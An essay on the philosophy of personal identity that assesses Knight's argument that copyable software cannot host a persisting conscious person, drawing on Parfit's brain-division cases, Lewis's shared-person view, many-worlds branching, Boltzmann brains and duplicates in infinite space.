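Knight concluded in 2025 that software cannot produce the conscious states of a persisting person, because anyone can copy software and run it on another computer. On this view, nobody could be uploaded to a computer, and any conscious AI would lack a persisting identity. The 2020 paper went further and concluded that computer consciousness is probably impossible.

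### Can one person have two futures?

Parfit worked through the same three answers about half a century earlier in *Personal Identity* (1971), using a case from the philosopher David Wiggins. A surgeon divides someone's brain and puts each half into a new body, and both people have the original's character and apparent memories. Since people have survived with half their brain destroyed, it would be strange if the operation killed the patient because both halves survived. Parfit asked, "How could a double success be a failure?" It would be equally strange if the patient became only one of the two people, because the halves are exactly alike.

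Parfit took "both" more seriously. He imagined disconnecting the two halves of his brain at will during a maths exam, so that each could try a different method on the last problem. In each stream of thought, he would be unaware of the other. When he reunited them, he would seem to remember doing both calculations. He thought something like this had already happened to epilepsy patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves, although people still disagree about how to interpret those cases.

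The exam shows that "Alice experiences both" can mean two things. She might have a single experience that contains both the lake and the desert, which relativity rules out. Or she might have two separate experiences, one of the lake and one of the desert. Relativity allows this because each experience would depend only on the matter around it.

Two separate experiences create a logical problem. If the Earth copy is Alice and the Mars copy is Alice, then the two copies are the same person. Yet they could live apart for 50 years and fail to recognise each other when they met. Parfit thought it would become intolerable to deny that they were different people. The problem would arise just as easily if both copies woke in the same room. Knight says the analysis doesn't strictly depend on special relativity, which he used because it made the argument clearer to him.

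Parfit's solution was that we don't need to ask which person is the original, because the patient's relation to each resulting person contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, even if the patient is identical to neither. He compared seeing division as death to refusing a drug that would double your years of life because you think taking it is death. With division, the extra years run at the same time. If Parfit is right, Identity is false in cases like Alice's, and we can't conclude anything from it about whether she can be copied.

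### Two people from the start

To keep the idea that people persist, the philosopher David Lewis suggested that a person who is going to divide is already two people who share the early part of their lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* compares them to two roads that run together for a while and then fork. On this view, two people shared Alice's body and all her thoughts before the scan. One of them goes on to see the lake and the other sees the desert, so no law of nature has to determine where Alice goes.

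This also deals with the copies made in 2030 and 2050. How many people shared Alice's early life depends on what happens later, but later events don't affect the past. Similarly, a woman can become a president's grandmother after her death without the election affecting her.

The drawback of Lewis's view is that a single thought can belong to two people. Parfit objected in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* that if one of them dies soon after the division, the survivor is somebody else, which isn't what the dead person wanted. He also compared Lewis's way of counting people to claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945.

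Lewis (1983) replied in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* that before the division, neither person can have a wish that is only about himself, because they share every thought. The closest they can come is "let at least one of us survive". He tested this on a form of insurance from a science fiction novel, much like the backup that Aaronson's climber makes. A company records a client's mind from time to time and, after a fatal accident, plays the latest recording into a blank brain. Lewis thought that anyone satisfied with this policy wants at least one of the people sharing their present life to survive, but not necessarily all of them.

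Parfit and Lewis disagree about what people should care about, but neither doubts that a person could have two successors. Knight assumes that one conscious state never belongs to more than one person, so he can't accept Lewis's account. That assumption is part of what his argument needs to establish.

### Surviving only if nobody else does

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a more common solution is that a person survives only if exactly one later person continues their mental life. The Earth copy would be Alice if it were the only copy, but once there is also a copy on Mars, neither copy is Alice. On some versions of this view, copying someone's brain state into another brain would kill them, even if the machine never harmed their body.

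Knight's use of relativity is most effective here. If being Alice makes a difference to what the Earth copy experiences, a machine on Mars can't remove that difference instantly. If it makes no such difference, there is no conflict with relativity, because the copy's status as Alice could change without anything happening to the copy, just as a book can become the last surviving copy because of a fire in a distant library.

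### Many worlds

On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, people divide without any scanner. Suppose a device measures Knight's lopsided qubit and causes the observer intense pain if the more likely result occurs. Afterwards, one branch contains an observer in pain, and another contains an observer who feels nothing unusual. Knight quotes a 2004 paper in which Lewis calls the future selves on all the branches "equally real and equally yours".

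Knight suspects that believers in many worlds would still fear the experiment, whatever they say about identity. They probably would, but we can learn little from that, because someone who expects to divide, with 99 per cent of the probability on a painful branch, has good reason to be afraid.

Decohered branches can't noticeably affect each other, so the question about Alice applies to them too. Does the observer go on to experience neither result, both, or only one? If Knight's reasoning is correct, anyone who accepts Identity has to reject many worlds without an experiment, even though the interpretation predicts the same everyday results as its rivals. This seems a good reason to doubt Identity, or at least Knight's strict version of it.

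### Does the reply from personal identity assume its conclusion?

Knight's general answer to these philosophers is that their best arguments against persisting identity are circular, because they assume that someone can copy a brain, which he denies.

The reply is partly right. A story about copying can show only that if copying is possible, then people don't persist in the strict sense. But that is logically equivalent to Knight's conclusion that if people persist in that sense, copying is impossible. Without further evidence, neither Identity nor the possibility of copying can be used to refute the other.

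But the reply doesn't cover every case. Wiggins's surgeon copies nothing and only moves the existing halves of a brain. Many-worlds branching doesn't involve a copying machine either. And Lewis's account was meant to defend the idea that people persist, not to argue against it.

Knight's strongest independent support for Identity is an argument about science. He says a scientist who prepares an experiment, carries it out and analyses the results would have no reason to trust her findings if she didn't expect to be the same person throughout. But laboratories routinely hand experiments from one shift to the next, and the later scientist needs a reliable record of what the earlier one did. A scanned copy of the scientist would have such a record too.

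Knight also argues that nearly everyone believes in persisting identity and that experience constantly confirms it. He imagines a travel agent who offers a customer a week in Tahiti for $10,000, or $6,000 to send an exact copy while the customer lies anaesthetised. Before choosing, most people would ask what they themselves would experience. As an example of confirmation, he says that someone who decides to eat an apple expects to taste it, and a moment later does. But a copy made between the decision and the first bite would also remember deciding and would also taste the apple. Knight says that no experiment could disprove persisting identity, and if so, tasting an apple can't be evidence for it.

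### What the argument excludes

Supervenience combines the claim that a physical state determines what an experience is like with the claim that it determines whose experience it is. Someone could accept the first and reject the second. The copies on Earth and Mars would then both wake up with all of Alice's memories, feeling exactly as she did, but their histories would determine who they were. They would be two people with the same kind of experience, and nobody would need to decide which future was Alice's.

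Knight responds that if the brain state doesn't determine who the person is, we should choose a larger physical state that does. But that larger state might have to include the brain's location or its unbroken past. Knight accepts that a state that depends on its location can't be copied elsewhere, and the reason is trivial. Like a perfectly forged banknote, the copy would lack only the original's history, and no law of physics has to prevent anyone from making it.

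The argument therefore doesn't exclude a duplicate whose experience is just like the original's. Knight agrees that two people could have experiences that felt identical. At most, he has shown that two diverging copies can't both be the original person, if a person can have only one future. His 2020 claim that something physical about the brain must prevent copying doesn't follow.

The same three questions arise when an amoeba divides. It seems odd to say that the original amoeba became neither of the new ones, both, or only one, but nobody concludes that a law of nature stops amoebas from dividing. Knight could reply that there is something it is like to be Alice, so the question of what she will experience must have an answer. Parfit attacked this belief in 1971, though he admitted that he couldn't disprove it and hoped only to make it seem implausible.

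### Puzzles are not evidence

Copying would create puzzles. Aaronson adapts one from Bostrom, in which a patient lies unconscious in a white room while an experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she makes a thousand copies of the patient and wakes each in an identical white room. If it lands tails, she wakes only the patient. Someone who wakes in a white room has to decide how likely heads is. Counting the people who might be waking gives odds of a thousand to one in favour of heads, while ignoring the copies gives even odds.

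Now suppose that after heads, 999 of the thousand rooms are blue and only one is white. A person who began with even odds and sees a white room should be almost sure that the coin landed tails, because heads would give only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a white room. A person who began with odds of a thousand to one for heads now gets even odds. No consistent rule gives even odds in both versions, though many people want that answer.

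Aaronson thinks such puzzles are a good reason to care whether minds can be copied, but he says they aren't evidence that copying is impossible, because the universe "has never shown any particular tendency to cater to human philosophical prejudices". Knight can reply that he has found a contradiction, not just a puzzle. But the contradiction depends on Identity. Much of his case for keeping Identity is that people find the alternative hard to accept, and Aaronson's warning applies to that part.

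### Duplicates that nobody makes

A duplicate could also arise by chance, as a Boltzmann brain would. If the universe keeps expanding forever, its last black holes will eventually evaporate and leave a thin, cold gas of photons, in which random fluctuations could very rarely produce a brain exactly like one that exists today. Aaronson gives the chance of a particular arrangement appearing at a given place and time as roughly

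1/e^S,

where S is the arrangement's entropy. For a 1.5-kilogram brain treated as water, S is about 4 × 10²⁶, so the chance is about one in 10^(2 × 10²⁶). Counting the energy needed to make the atoms would make it much smaller still. But over unlimited time, anything with a fixed chance above zero should happen again and again.

These Boltzmann brains are a problem for cosmology because in some models they vastly outnumber evolved brains. Knight cites the physicist Sean Carroll's objection that such models are "cognitively unstable". If such a model were true, our evidence for it would probably be a random fluctuation in our heads. That is a good reason to reject a theory in which most observers are accidents, but it doesn't show that a single accidental brain is impossible.

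If space is infinite, duplicates may already exist. Tegmark, in *Parallel Universes*, estimates that the nearest identical copy of any given person is about 10^(10²⁹) metres away. The estimate assumes that space is infinite and fairly evenly filled with matter, and that every possible starting arrangement occurs somewhere. Because the number of possible arrangements is finite, a large enough space will repeat them. *Many Worlds in Context* (2009) calls the figure crude. The unit of distance makes no practical difference, since converting metres to light years (about 10¹⁶ metres each) would only subtract 16 from an exponent of 10²⁹.

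The same paper estimates that an identical region 100 light years in radius lies about 10^(10⁹¹) metres away. Nothing from outside could reach the centre of either region for a century, so people at the two centres would have the same experiences until then, unless quantum chance made their experiences differ sooner. A copy of everything we can observe should lie about 10^(10¹¹⁵) metres away.

Most of the suspected obstacles to copying can't prevent duplicates that arise by chance. These duplicates don't depend on measurement, so it doesn't matter that measuring a brain disturbs it or that uncertainty limits the precision. The no-cloning theorem rules out a reliable copying procedure but not a coincidence. Greater size makes a match rarer but not impossible, because the Bekenstein bound allows a brain-sized region only a finite number of distinguishable states. Even if a conscious state depended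 on entanglement with distant galaxies, a large enough region would repeat the galaxies too, and only a physical basis that included all of space could never recur.

Knight's Unique History Theorem would rule out chance duplicates, but the relativity argument does not. Knight says he would not experience anything through a Boltzmann brain, because either it is not a sufficient copy of his own brain or its conscious state lacks a persisting identity. But someone else might have an experience exactly like his.

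Aaronson considers two distant Earths that are identical until a quantum fluctuation makes them diverge. On one, "you" take a job in a new city, and on the other "you" stay at home. He asks how likely it is that you take the job. The answer might be a half, but it might be one or zero if only one of the two people is really you. Even a complete physical description of both Earths doesn't answer the question. This is essentially Alice's situation, and Aaronson sees it as a gap in what we can learn about ourselves from physics. The gap gives no reason to think that one of the Earths can't exist. According to *The Mathematical Universe* (2007), many-worlds branches add nothing fundamentally new to an infinite universe of this kind.

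Nobody knows whether space is infinite. Aaronson notes that it appears flat as far as astronomers can measure, which fits an infinite universe, but a finite universe could also be flat if it closed up on itself. Even if distant duplicates exist, they would be no use to Parfit's traveller, because the expansion of the universe would keep them permanently out of reach, and nobody could ever find one or check that it matched.
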